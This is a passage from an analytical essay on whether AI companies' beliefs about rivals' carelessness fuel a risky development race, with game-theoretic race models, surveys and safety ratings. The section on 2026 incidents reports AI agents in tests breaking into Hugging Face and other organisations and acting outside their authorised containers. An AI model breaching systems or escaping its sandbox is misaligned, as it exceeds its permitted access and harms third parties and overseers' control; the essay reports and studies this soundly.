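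Researchers with a strong bias towards their own company would probably not have published the first of these findings. But this is weak evidence of how Anthropic views OpenAI as a company, because the researchers were scoring the behaviour of finished models from transcripts. Suspicion can have far more influence on a guess about what Altman would do if a safety test threatened a profitable release, and such guesses matter more to the decision to race.

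### What staff believe

Public statements come from a handful of executives and from people who have resigned, and neither group is typical of employees. Surveying staff at each company could give a better picture, if they were asked to estimate the chance that each leading developer, including their own, would cause a catastrophe. No published survey seems to have done this.

Existing surveys ask about AI as a whole. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Fortune (2026) cites these figures in another article on Coxon's resignation. The figures show that worry is common in the field, but they don't show which developers the researchers worry about.

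Job changes are rough evidence of which developers employees consider safer. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in May 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. If employees at both companies had thought their own employer was the safest, and had chosen where to work for that reason alone, few would have moved in either direction. But people also change jobs for money, for interesting work and to join a fast-growing company, so the figure alone is weak evidence of their views on safety.

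A good survey would have to allow for people like Coxon, who already thought Anthropic was safer when he joined. It could ask people for their views of competitors before they joined and again a year later. If those views became much more negative without any news to explain the change, that would look like bias.

### Safety ratings

Outside ratings give some support to Anthropic's view of itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower AI development, has a panel of experts grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, Musk's xAI, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

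SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, also ranked Anthropic first in July 2025, with a score of 35 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The top two places are the same in both ratings, but the positions of Meta and Google DeepMind differ, which suggests that the lower rankings depend a good deal on what the raters count.

If all eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's index believed themselves safer than average, some would have to be wrong, as with the drivers, but the belief alone would not show which. If the grades were accurate, the three companies with a C or C+ would be right and the other five wrong. Anthropic's belief would then be true, though it might hold that belief for bad reasons and might overestimate its lead. In SaferAI's rating, it leads OpenAI by only two percentage points, which is a weak basis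 for a strategy.

The grades may not accurately measure how dangerous each company is. Both organisations rate mainly what companies publish and promise, such as their policies, tests and governance. A company with excellent documents could still build the system that causes a catastrophe. No company got better than a D on the part of the index about preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI. The ratings also came out before both leading companies lost control of models during tests in 2026.

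### The incidents of 2026

Incidents might seem fairer evidence than grades, because they show what happened rather than what a company promised. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached real computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's case involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

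At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

It is hard to say which company's incidents were worse. Anthropic's models broke into more organisations, while OpenAI's attack involved hundreds of agents working together. A proper comparison would require knowing how many such tests each company ran, how capable the models were and how thoroughly each company searched its records afterwards, since a more thorough search will find more incidents.

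Counts of incidents also depend on what companies choose to disclose. In a letter of 2 September 2026, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment in which it was supposed to stay (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Without that number from every developer, a ranking by known incidents would favour companies that disclosed less.

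How a company explains its own incidents may be more revealing than their number. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, discusses a list of Anthropic's failings compiled by Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode. One item is a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Blaming one's failures on circumstances is a familiar form of self-serving bias, but the misconfiguration was real and may have been most of the explanation. Showing bias would require evidence that Anthropic explained a similar failure at OpenAI less generously.

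The incidents showed that any employee at either company who thought only the other would let its models attack strangers was wrong. The companies' relative safety can also change quickly. Brockman said in November that OpenAI had moved 25 percent of its production engineers to security work after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's founders formed their opinion of OpenAI before they left it in 2021. That opinion could have been accurate then and be out of date now, even if no one was biased.

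### Whether the statements are sincere

Much of this evidence consists of what companies say about themselves, and companies gain from seeming safer than their rivals. PBS notes that Anthropic has long pitched itself as the more responsible of the leading developers. Amodei has said this helps with hiring. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* recounts his claim that many recruits told him they had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, since the other companies then become more interested in the practice. The hiring benefit would also give Anthropic a reason to advertise its caution even if its leaders privately thought OpenAI was just as careful.

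Developers may have a financial motive for what they say about safety. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Developers may also want to influence regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would favour it.

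Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed with Sacks, judging from long experience of corporate talk that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". That is only one journalist's impression, but Coxon's testimony supports it. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their public statements to sound sensible, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had little to gain from saying this.

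Both of them mainly vouch that the fear of AI is sincere, though, and a person can sincerely fear AI while exaggerating a competitor's faults. In this testimony, only Coxon's remark that Anthropic's staff think nobody else will act responsibly bears directly on rivals.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests a possibility between sincerity and deceit. Executives may accept the arguments about danger without feeling them, so that what they say, what they tell themselves and what they expect all differ. The same could be true of what they say about competitors. Someone who has said for years that a rival is reckless might never have considered whether they believe it enough to bet on it.

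Actions that set a developer back are harder to fake than statements. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

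The six-week delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the danger of their own systems seriously, but it fits less well with an extreme distrust of competitors. Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and a company that fully believed this would be reluctant to give rivals that time. Its leaders may have thought their lead would survive the delay, or that OpenAI would slow down as well. Either way, they do not seem to regard every week a rival gains as a disaster.

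## How the belief makes extra risk look reasonable

The extra risk a developer takes because it distrusts its rival depends on what it stands to win or lose and on how much cutting corners speeds it up. A small model with two developers and invented numbers can illustrate one such decision.

### One developer's choice

Two developers race to build a very capable AI, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. One developer has to decide how much risk to accept. Its accepted risk is *r*, its perceived rival risk is *s*, and its chance of winning is *p*. Winning without a catastrophe is worth *W* to it, and losing without one is worth *L*. A catastrophe costs it *D*, whoever causes it. The value it expects from the race is

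*p*[(1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*] + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*)*L* − *sD*]

The part multiplied by *p* is what the developer expects if it wins, and the part multiplied by 1 − *p* is what it expects if it loses.

Suppose the developer cuts a month of testing. It finishes sooner, so *p* rises, but its system is more dangerous, so *r* rises too. The higher *r* matters only if the developer wins, because otherwise the outcome depends on the rival's system. The cut is therefore worthwhile if the benefit of a better chance of winning outweighs the harm from the added danger in the cases where the developer wins.

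The value of a better chance of winning depends on how much better winning is than losing, which is (1 − *r*)*W* − (1 − *s*)*L* + (*s* − *r*)*D*. If *s* equals *r*, this reduces to (1 − *r*)(*W* − *L*), so only the prize gap, *W* − *L*, gives the developer a reason to want to win. If *s* is greater than *r*, the last term is positive and grows with *D*, so fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to race.

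Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the disappearance of *D* the "cancellation effect". In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. Each compares deploying now with letting its rival deploy an equally safe system. A catastrophe would hurt both states equally, so its size does not affect the value at which they deploy. Tan concludes that the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe would not deter them.

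That conclusion holds only if the states cannot choose how safe the system is when they compare the two options. A developer that can choose its own *r* is still exposed to every point of risk it adds, because it might win. In the two-developer model, a larger *D* therefore makes unbiased developers more careful, even though *D* drops out of the comparison between winning and losing.

Tan also considers a state that thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. For that state, going first has an extra value, the "saviour premium", equal to *D* times the difference between the two chances of safety. If the state sees a difference of 10 percentage points, the premium is 0.1 when *D* is 1 and 0.5 when *D* is 5. So among states that hold this belief, those that fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

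### How the baseline rises

To put numbers on the developer's choice, let *W* be 1, *L* be 0 and *D* be 1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. The rival's actual risk is *q*. The developer has an even chance of winning if it runs the same risk as its rival, and gains 1.25 points of winning chance for each point of risk it takes beyond that:

*p* = 0.5 + 1.25(*r* − *q*)

The developer may misjudge its rival, so *s* = *q* + *b*, where *b* is the bias.

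Suppose first that neither developer is biased and both run a 10 percent risk. Winning is then worth 0.8 to each and losing is worth −0.1. If one developer raises its risk to 11 percent, its chance of winning rises by 1.25 points, which adds about 0.011 to its expected payoff. The extra risk subtracts 0.01, because the developer wins half the time, and a catastrophe then turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. The increase is therefore just worth making. The developer does best at 12.5 percent, where raising the risk further would no longer increase its expected payoff.

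Setting the derivative of the expected value with respect to *r* to zero gives 1.25(1 − 2*r* + *s*) = 2*p*. Substituting for *p* and *s* gives the developer's best reply to any rival:

*r* = 0.05 + 0.75*q* + 0.25*b*

If both developers start at 10 percent risk and keep responding to each other, they go to 12.5, then 14.4, then 15.8 percent, and settle at 20 percent. This is the ratchet effect that Armstrong and colleagues described. The developers would suffer in the catastrophe like everyone else, but that doesn't make them careful enough. At 20 percent, the race is worth only 0.2 to each of them, compared with 0.5 if neither took any risk.

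Now suppose each developer overrates the other's risk by 10 points, so each runs 20 percent but believes the other runs 30. Each responds by raising its own risk to 22.5 percent, then 24.4, then 25.8, and eventually 30. The mistake directly causes only the first 2.5 points of that increase. The other 7.5 come from each developer reacting to a real increase in the other's risk.

Neither developer would notice anything wrong with its own conduct, because each always believes it is the more careful one. At the first step, each takes a 22.5 percent risk and thinks its rival is taking 30 percent. Once their risk levels settle, each takes 30 percent and thinks its rival is taking 40 percent. Each also correctly sees that its rival is taking more risk than before, which could easily strengthen its suspicion.

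If only one developer is biased, it settles at a risk of about 25.7 percent and its unbiased rival at about 24.3 percent. The unbiased developer judges everything correctly but still takes over 4 percentage points more risk than it would against an unbiased rival. An outsider who could measure both risks would find them almost equal and would have trouble telling which developer was biased.

The opposite error makes the race safer. If each developer underestimates the other's risk by 10 percentage points, both settle at a 10 percent risk, and each believes the other is taking none. The race is then worth 0.35 to each, more than if they had judged each other accurately.

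Self-serving bias may also lead a developer to overrate its own care. If each developer judges its rival correctly but underrates its own risk by 10 points, both settle at 40 percent. This mistake does twice as much harm as overrating the rival's risk because, with these payoffs, a point of error about a developer's own system changes the value of winning by 2 points, while a point of error about the rival's changes the value of losing by 1.

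| What the developers get wrong | Actual risk they settle at | What each believes in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% each | Both run 20% |
| Both overrate the rival by 10 points | 30% each | I run 30%, my rival runs 40% |
| Both underrate their own risk by 10 points | 40% each | I run 30%, my rival runs 40% |
| Both underrate the rival by 10 points | 10% each | I run 10%, my rival runs none |

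Developers that overestimate how dangerous their rival is hold the same beliefs as developers that underestimate how dangerous they are themselves. Asking for their estimates would therefore not reveal whether the true risk was 30 or 40 percent.

### What the numbers depend on

For other payoffs, two equally biased developers settle at

*r* = 1 − (*W* + *D*) / [2*k*(*W* − *L*)] + *b*(*L* + *D*) / (*W* − *L*)

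where *k* is the gain in winning chance per point of extra risk, 1.25 in the example. Each point of shared bias adds (*L* + *D*)/(*W* − *L*) points of risk. The numerator is how much worse a catastrophe is than losing safely, and the denominator is the prize gap. In the example both are 1, so 10 points of bias add 10 points of risk.

If *D* is 1.5 instead of 1, two unbiased developers settle at zero risk because the catastrophe is bad enough to deter them. But if both have a bias of 10 points, they settle at 15 percent. Greater fear of catastrophe makes the developers safer if they judge each other correctly, but it also makes their mistakes about each other more harmful.

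The formula holds only while the result lies between 0 and 100 percent. It assumes that the developers have the same payoffs and the same bias, that they care only about expected value, and that each extra point of risk raises the chance of winning by the same amount. Real developers may not fit these assumptions. In a model by Polborn (2025), for instance, players can value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are equilibria.

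The bias also has to stay the same size as the rival's true risk changes. If each developer instead always believes that its rival runs a 30 percent risk, both settle at 25 percent, because the belief becomes less wrong as the rival's true risk rises.

A more questionable assumption is that a developer can misjudge how dangerous its rival is and still know how fast the rival is going. A developer that thinks its rival skips safety tests would probably also think that skipping them saves the rival time. If both developers also overestimate each other's speed in this way, 10 points of bias take both from 20 to 50 percent. The example could therefore considerably understate the effect of bias.

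This account could also overstate the effect of the bias. In Gan's model, where the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, this kind of bias has no effect unless it changes how fast the developer expects its rival to go.

No one has measured how much speed an AI company gains from each point of extra risk, so the 20 and 30 percent figures are only illustrative. Some evidence suggests that people respond to each other roughly as the two developers do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a few simple strategies that depended on the opponent's behaviour were enough to reproduce the participants' choices. But this does not show that people overrate how dangerous their opponent is.

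### More rivals and more information

The unbiased half of this calculation is a special case of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each team's capability in that model is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and a low *μ* means that a team can easily overtake a better one by taking more risk. The payoffs are 1 for building a successful AI, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each one settles at a risk of

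1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or at zero if *μ* is at least *en*. On this scale, the two developers have an enmity of 0.5, because losing safely is halfway between catastrophe and winning. Their gain of 1.25 points of winning chance per point of risk corresponds to a *μ* of 0.8. The formula gives 20 percent, as before.

With the same enmity and the same *μ*, three teams would settle at 47 percent and five teams at 68 percent. Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals wins less often, so it is less likely to suffer from the danger of its own system. With five equal teams, another team wins four times out of five, and the danger then comes from that team's system.

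Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 0.8:

- 20 percent if no team knows any capability
- 64 percent if each team knows only its own
- 49 percent if each team knows both

A team that knows it is weak also knows it is unlikely to win without taking large risks. With these numbers, a team that finds its capability is 0.4, half the maximum, runs a 73 percent risk. If both teams' capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close they are, because the leading team can be careful without falling behind only if its lead is big.

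When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can slightly lower the chance of disaster, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At a *μ* of 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

These results concern information about capability. The teams in the model always know how much risk their rivals will take, so the model does not show what happens if they also learn that they have misjudged one another's safety. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), also finds that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the danger.

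### Leaders and laggards

The two developers above are equally good at building AI, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) looks at races in which one side knows more than the other. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

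In one numerical example, deploying AI at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11 percent chance of disaster, and deploying it one level below that limit carries a 1 percent chance. A state that is a level behind can deploy only the basic version, at an 11 percent risk. If it catches up, the risk of deploying that version falls to 1 percent.

The state that is behind gambles if enmity is high enough that it badly wants to win and the basic version works well enough to give it a decent chance. Otherwise it waits. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. Gambling by the state that is behind fits the experiment in which participants who had fallen behind leaned towards unsafe choices, although that experiment tested a different game.

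The leader may respond by taking more risk, to finish the race before the other state causes a disaster. This is the case where *s* exceeds *r*, and the leader is right. Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how much the other knows, so the leader needs no bias to conclude that its rival is more dangerous. Self-serving bias could make a developer reason the same way when its rival is in fact no more dangerous than itself.

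The main results don't depend on the wish to pre-empt a rival's disaster, though. They still held when Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so that stopping the other state is no longer a reason to hurry.

The model also helps explain why overrating one's own safety is so harmful. In another example, where enmity is low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent they hold back, and neither deploys anything while one of them is behind. Making the technology safer can therefore increase the overall danger, because states may then use versions they would otherwise have avoided. If both states believed the risk was 15 percent when it was really 25, they would presumably deploy as if it were 15, without any of the benefit of safer technology.

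### Disliking a rival and misjudging it

In the two-developer model, enmity lowers *L*, and an exaggerated belief about the rival's danger raises *s*. Either can occur without the other. A developer might believe that its rival's AI would be safe and obedient, but expect the rival to use it to rule the world. A developer might also be on friendly terms with a rival it considers reckless.

Fear alone can lead a developer to take risks. Suppose it would be just as happy with a rival's success as with its own, so that *W* and *L* are both 1 and its enmity is zero. It knows that its rival runs a 30 percent risk. If the developer takes no risk, it has a 12.5 percent chance of winning, and the total chance of catastrophe is about 26 percent. Its best choice is to run a 10 percent risk, which doubles its chance of winning and cuts the total chance of catastrophe to 25 percent.

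If the rival is just as fast but its system has only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same decision raises the total chance from about 4.4 to 6.3 percent. The developer would have made the world more dangerous while sincerely trying to protect it, and nothing about its intentions would give anyone a reason to doubt its judgement.

Enmity also changes how much a mistaken belief matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if there are two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability, a shared bias of *b* would add *b*(1 − *e*)/*e* to the risk. The table gives the result for *μ* = 0.8.

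| Enmity | Risk without bias | Risk if both overrate the rival by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

At an enmity of 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. It has no reason to care whether the rival's system is safe, so misjudging that safety makes no difference. Bias matters most among teams that do not hate each other and would otherwise be careful. Self-serving bias is therefore a poor explanation of a race between bitter enemies, who would take large risks anyway.

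Several newer models also produce races without any bias, including those in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026).

Enmity and misjudgement are hard to tell apart from the outside because both make a developer hurry. The clearest test would be whether the developer would slow down if someone proved that its rival was at least as careful as itself. It would if it had only misjudged the rival, but it would have little reason to if it feared the rival's power. The early emails between OpenAI's founders read mostly like enmity, while Coxon's account of Anthropic's staff describes a belief about how careful others are.

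Enmity toward a rival and the belief that it is careless may well occur together. People who dislike a rival are probably quicker to believe that it is careless, and someone who thinks a company could kill everyone will hardly want it to succeed. Both Armstrong and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues recommend building trust between rivals, but that can mean reducing enmity or correcting beliefs about carelessness. Merging two companies would reduce enmity by giving them a common prize. An honest safety audit would correct a mistaken belief about a rival's carelessness, but it would not reassure a developer that fears what the rival will do after winning.

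## How differing beliefs raise the risk everyone accepts

Two AI developers may judge each other fairly and still disagree about how dangerous the technology is. In the exchange that prompted Shulman's comment, Matthew Barnett thought that such disagreement explained the apparent race. The less worried developer has less reason to hold back, and the other has to decide whether to keep up. How much this adds to the total risk depends on how far apart their estimates of the danger are, and on what a developer gains by staying careful after its rival has stopped being careful.

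### How far apart the estimates are

In December 2024 AI Impacts again asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and it published the answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 26 percent of researchers put the chance at 25 percent or more, and 49 percent put it below 10 percent.

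About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied to its survey. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because it took its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. So although the survey is a good guide to how much the field disagrees, it is a poor guide to disagreement among the people running an AI race.

The gap is far wider between groups chosen for their disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 forecasters and AI experts. The concerned participants gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 percent. The two sides then worked through the question together, and neither moved far towards the other, so their disagreement doesn't seem to come from being unfamiliar with each other's arguments.

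Survey estimates vary partly because surveys define disaster differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. In mid-2026 the median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and its 272 experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10 percent chance of reaching it within five years. Two developers could therefore seem to disagree about the danger only because they define it differently or expect AI to progress at different speeds.

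Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard nearly the same question as AI Impacts, and their median answer before the event was about 50 percent. Estimates vary even within one panel of experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

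Few heads of AI companies have put a number on the risk, and their estimates cover different outcomes. In February 2025 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he saw a 20 percent chance of annihilation. At an Axios event that September, Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go very badly. Hassabis declined to give a figure in a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, though he thought the risk was probably not negligible. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist but did not run the company, put the risk below 1 percent in 2023.

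Employees' figures are no easier to compare. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). None of these people gave separate figures for their own company and for its rivals. Beliefs could vary much less among those who decide how fast to develop AI than among researchers in general, but nobody has measured this.

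The risk a developer accepts depends on both its estimate of the danger and how much danger it will tolerate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in exchange for global leadership in AI. The least worried developer might therefore be one that has carefully considered a 20 percent risk and decided that the potential gain is worth it.

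### Familiarity with safety research

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts, mostly academics, how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research and whether they agreed with common objections to it. One of the terms was scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than their overseers. Of the respondents who knew this term fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

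Another of Field's terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people may also know the research because they already worried about AI and so had more reason to read about it. About 9 percent of his respondents were safety researchers, who need these terms for their work and presumably chose it because they were worried, and he recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI safety. He also gave participants a short text to read during the survey. It barely changed anyone's mind, although a few minutes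 of reading is a weak test.

If ignorance makes people less worried, the least worried developer in a race would tend to be the one that understands the danger least. That might apply to a newcomer, but it's a poor explanation of any difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have known the arguments about AI risk for about a decade. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016.

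### One optimist out of five

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a problem that can arise when any one of several people can do something that affects them all, even if they are all well informed and well meaning. The person most optimistic about the act decides whether it happens, and that person's estimate of its value is usually too high.

Suppose five developers are each considering a hasty AI project whose true value to the world is −1. Each makes an independent estimate of that value, which is right on average but has a standard error of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. A developer therefore goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42 percent, so at least one goes ahead 58 percent of the time.

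In general, if the act's true value is *V* and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of *n* agents goes ahead is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ⁿ

Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse. Whoever wins a painting has outbid every other bidder, and so has probably overestimated its value.

Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

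None of the five developers in this example is selfish or biased, but real companies also want the prize. If each developer expected to gain an extra 0.5 for itself by going ahead, it would do so whenever it estimated the project's value to the world at more than −0.5. A single developer would then go ahead 31 percent of the time, and at least one of the five would do so 84 percent of the time.

However, the calculation exaggerates the problem if the developers tend to make the same mistakes. People at AI companies read the same papers, and the companies hire from one another. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five went ahead would fall from 58 to about 41 percent. But shared errors are also harder to notice, because nobody disagrees. An extreme case appears in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*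 (2026), which put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. These models have learned from much the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts.

### Conformity and the opposite error

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such a situation who want to act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's excess of rash acts. They could pool their evidence, take a vote, or follow existing laws and customs. If they cannot communicate, each can ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly. In one of the paper's examples, two agents should each go ahead only if they estimate the act's value to be above 0.54, and four agents only if they estimate it to be above about 1.

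A group that overcorrects makes the opposite mistake of blocking good acts. Davis (2020) stresses this in *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*. If any reviewer on a board can stop an article, the most pessimistic reviewer decides whether it gets published. The original paper on the curse makes the same point about treaties that every signatory has to ratify.

The table compares some rules for a group of five, using the same errors as before.

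| Rule | Chance that the group carries out an act worth −1 | Chance that it carries out an act worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can go ahead | 58% | Over 99% |
| One fixed member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Any member can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

A veto is clearly the safest rule if a bad act would cause extinction and a good act would only bring a new product to market a year earlier. A majority vote looks best when taking a bad act and blocking a good one would be about equally harmful.

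Who gets a vote also matters. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though most of them are not in a position to do either. A vote among the companies able to build such systems might well go the other way, partly because people who think the systems are too dangerous are less likely to start a company that builds them. Bostrom and colleagues noticed this problem but did not resolve it.

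They also admit that history does not clearly support their principle, since much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general rule of conformity would only slow progress. On this view, people who want to stop something dangerous should argue about the specific harm, and in fields such as weapons technology the harms are widely known anyway. That last claim doesn't apply to AI, where experts' estimates of the harm differ by a factor of more than 100.

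Stuart Armstrong, lead author on the 2013 race model, thought the unilateralist's curse was serious where no checks yet exist to keep one person's optimism from doing harm, and he named future AI as an example. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he pointed out that societies have often set up such checks. A chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects, for instance, should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the side effects.

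The principle is also hard to follow for the developers who most need it, because they have to know that they are unusually optimistic before they can correct for it. A developer that projects its own views onto its rivals, as the students with the advertising boards did, will think that most of them would vote for the project too.

### Why careful developers match the careless one

In the unilateralist's curse, careful agents only suffer the consequences of the optimist's actions. In an AI race they can also respond, and Polborn's 2025 model shows why they might do so by becoming less careful themselves.

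Each player in the model chooses a number *x* for its technology. A higher *x* means fewer restrictions, which makes the technology both stronger and more dangerous. If any player's *x* exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is therefore *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ), where *x*ₘₐₓ is the highest *x* that any player chooses.

Polborn takes the idea from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If it could, it would not have mattered whose bomb went off. Hans Bethe was sure there was no danger, but others were less certain. Arthur Compton decided he would stop the project if the chance was above about three in a million.

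If there is no catastrophe, player *i* wins the prize with probability

*x*ᵢᵅ / (*x*₁ᵅ + *x*₂ᵅ + … + *x*ₙᵅ)

The exponent *α* measures how decisive the contest is. With two players and an *α* of 3, a player whose *x* is 10 percent higher than its rival's wins 57 percent of the time. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, losing safely is worth 0, and winning is worth *π*. If *π* is 0.1, a player will accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points.

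A player that is more restrained than its rival can loosen its restrictions to the rival's level without adding to the danger, because the rival already determines the danger. Doing so improves its chance of winning, so every player loosens its restrictions to match the least restrained one. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restraint.

Going above the common level, however, does make a catastrophe more likely, so a level is stable only if no player wants to exceed it. The player that values winning most is the first to want to. If that player is content to stay, the rest are too, so its preferences alone determine which levels are stable. The same levels would be stable even if the other players feared a catastrophe ten times as much.

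The highest possible level is always stable, since one player's restraint is useless when the others show none. Players who move one after another would settle on the safest stable level instead. Polborn works this out for a case in which the danger rises in proportion to *x*. The chance of catastrophe is then

1 / [1 + *n*²(1 + *π*/*n*) / ((*n* − 1)*απ*)]

With two players, a prize of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 3, the expression in square brackets is 15, so the chance of catastrophe is 1/15, or about 6.7 percent. Each player's expected payoff is −0.02, which is worse than losing safely. Holding back wouldn't help either player, because the other would still run the same risk and would be more likely to win. If the decisiveness is 30, the chance of catastrophe rises to 42 percent.

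### When the players disagree about the danger

Polborn's players differ in how much they value winning, but all have the same beliefs about the danger. He does not consider differing beliefs, though his linear example is easy to extend to that case.

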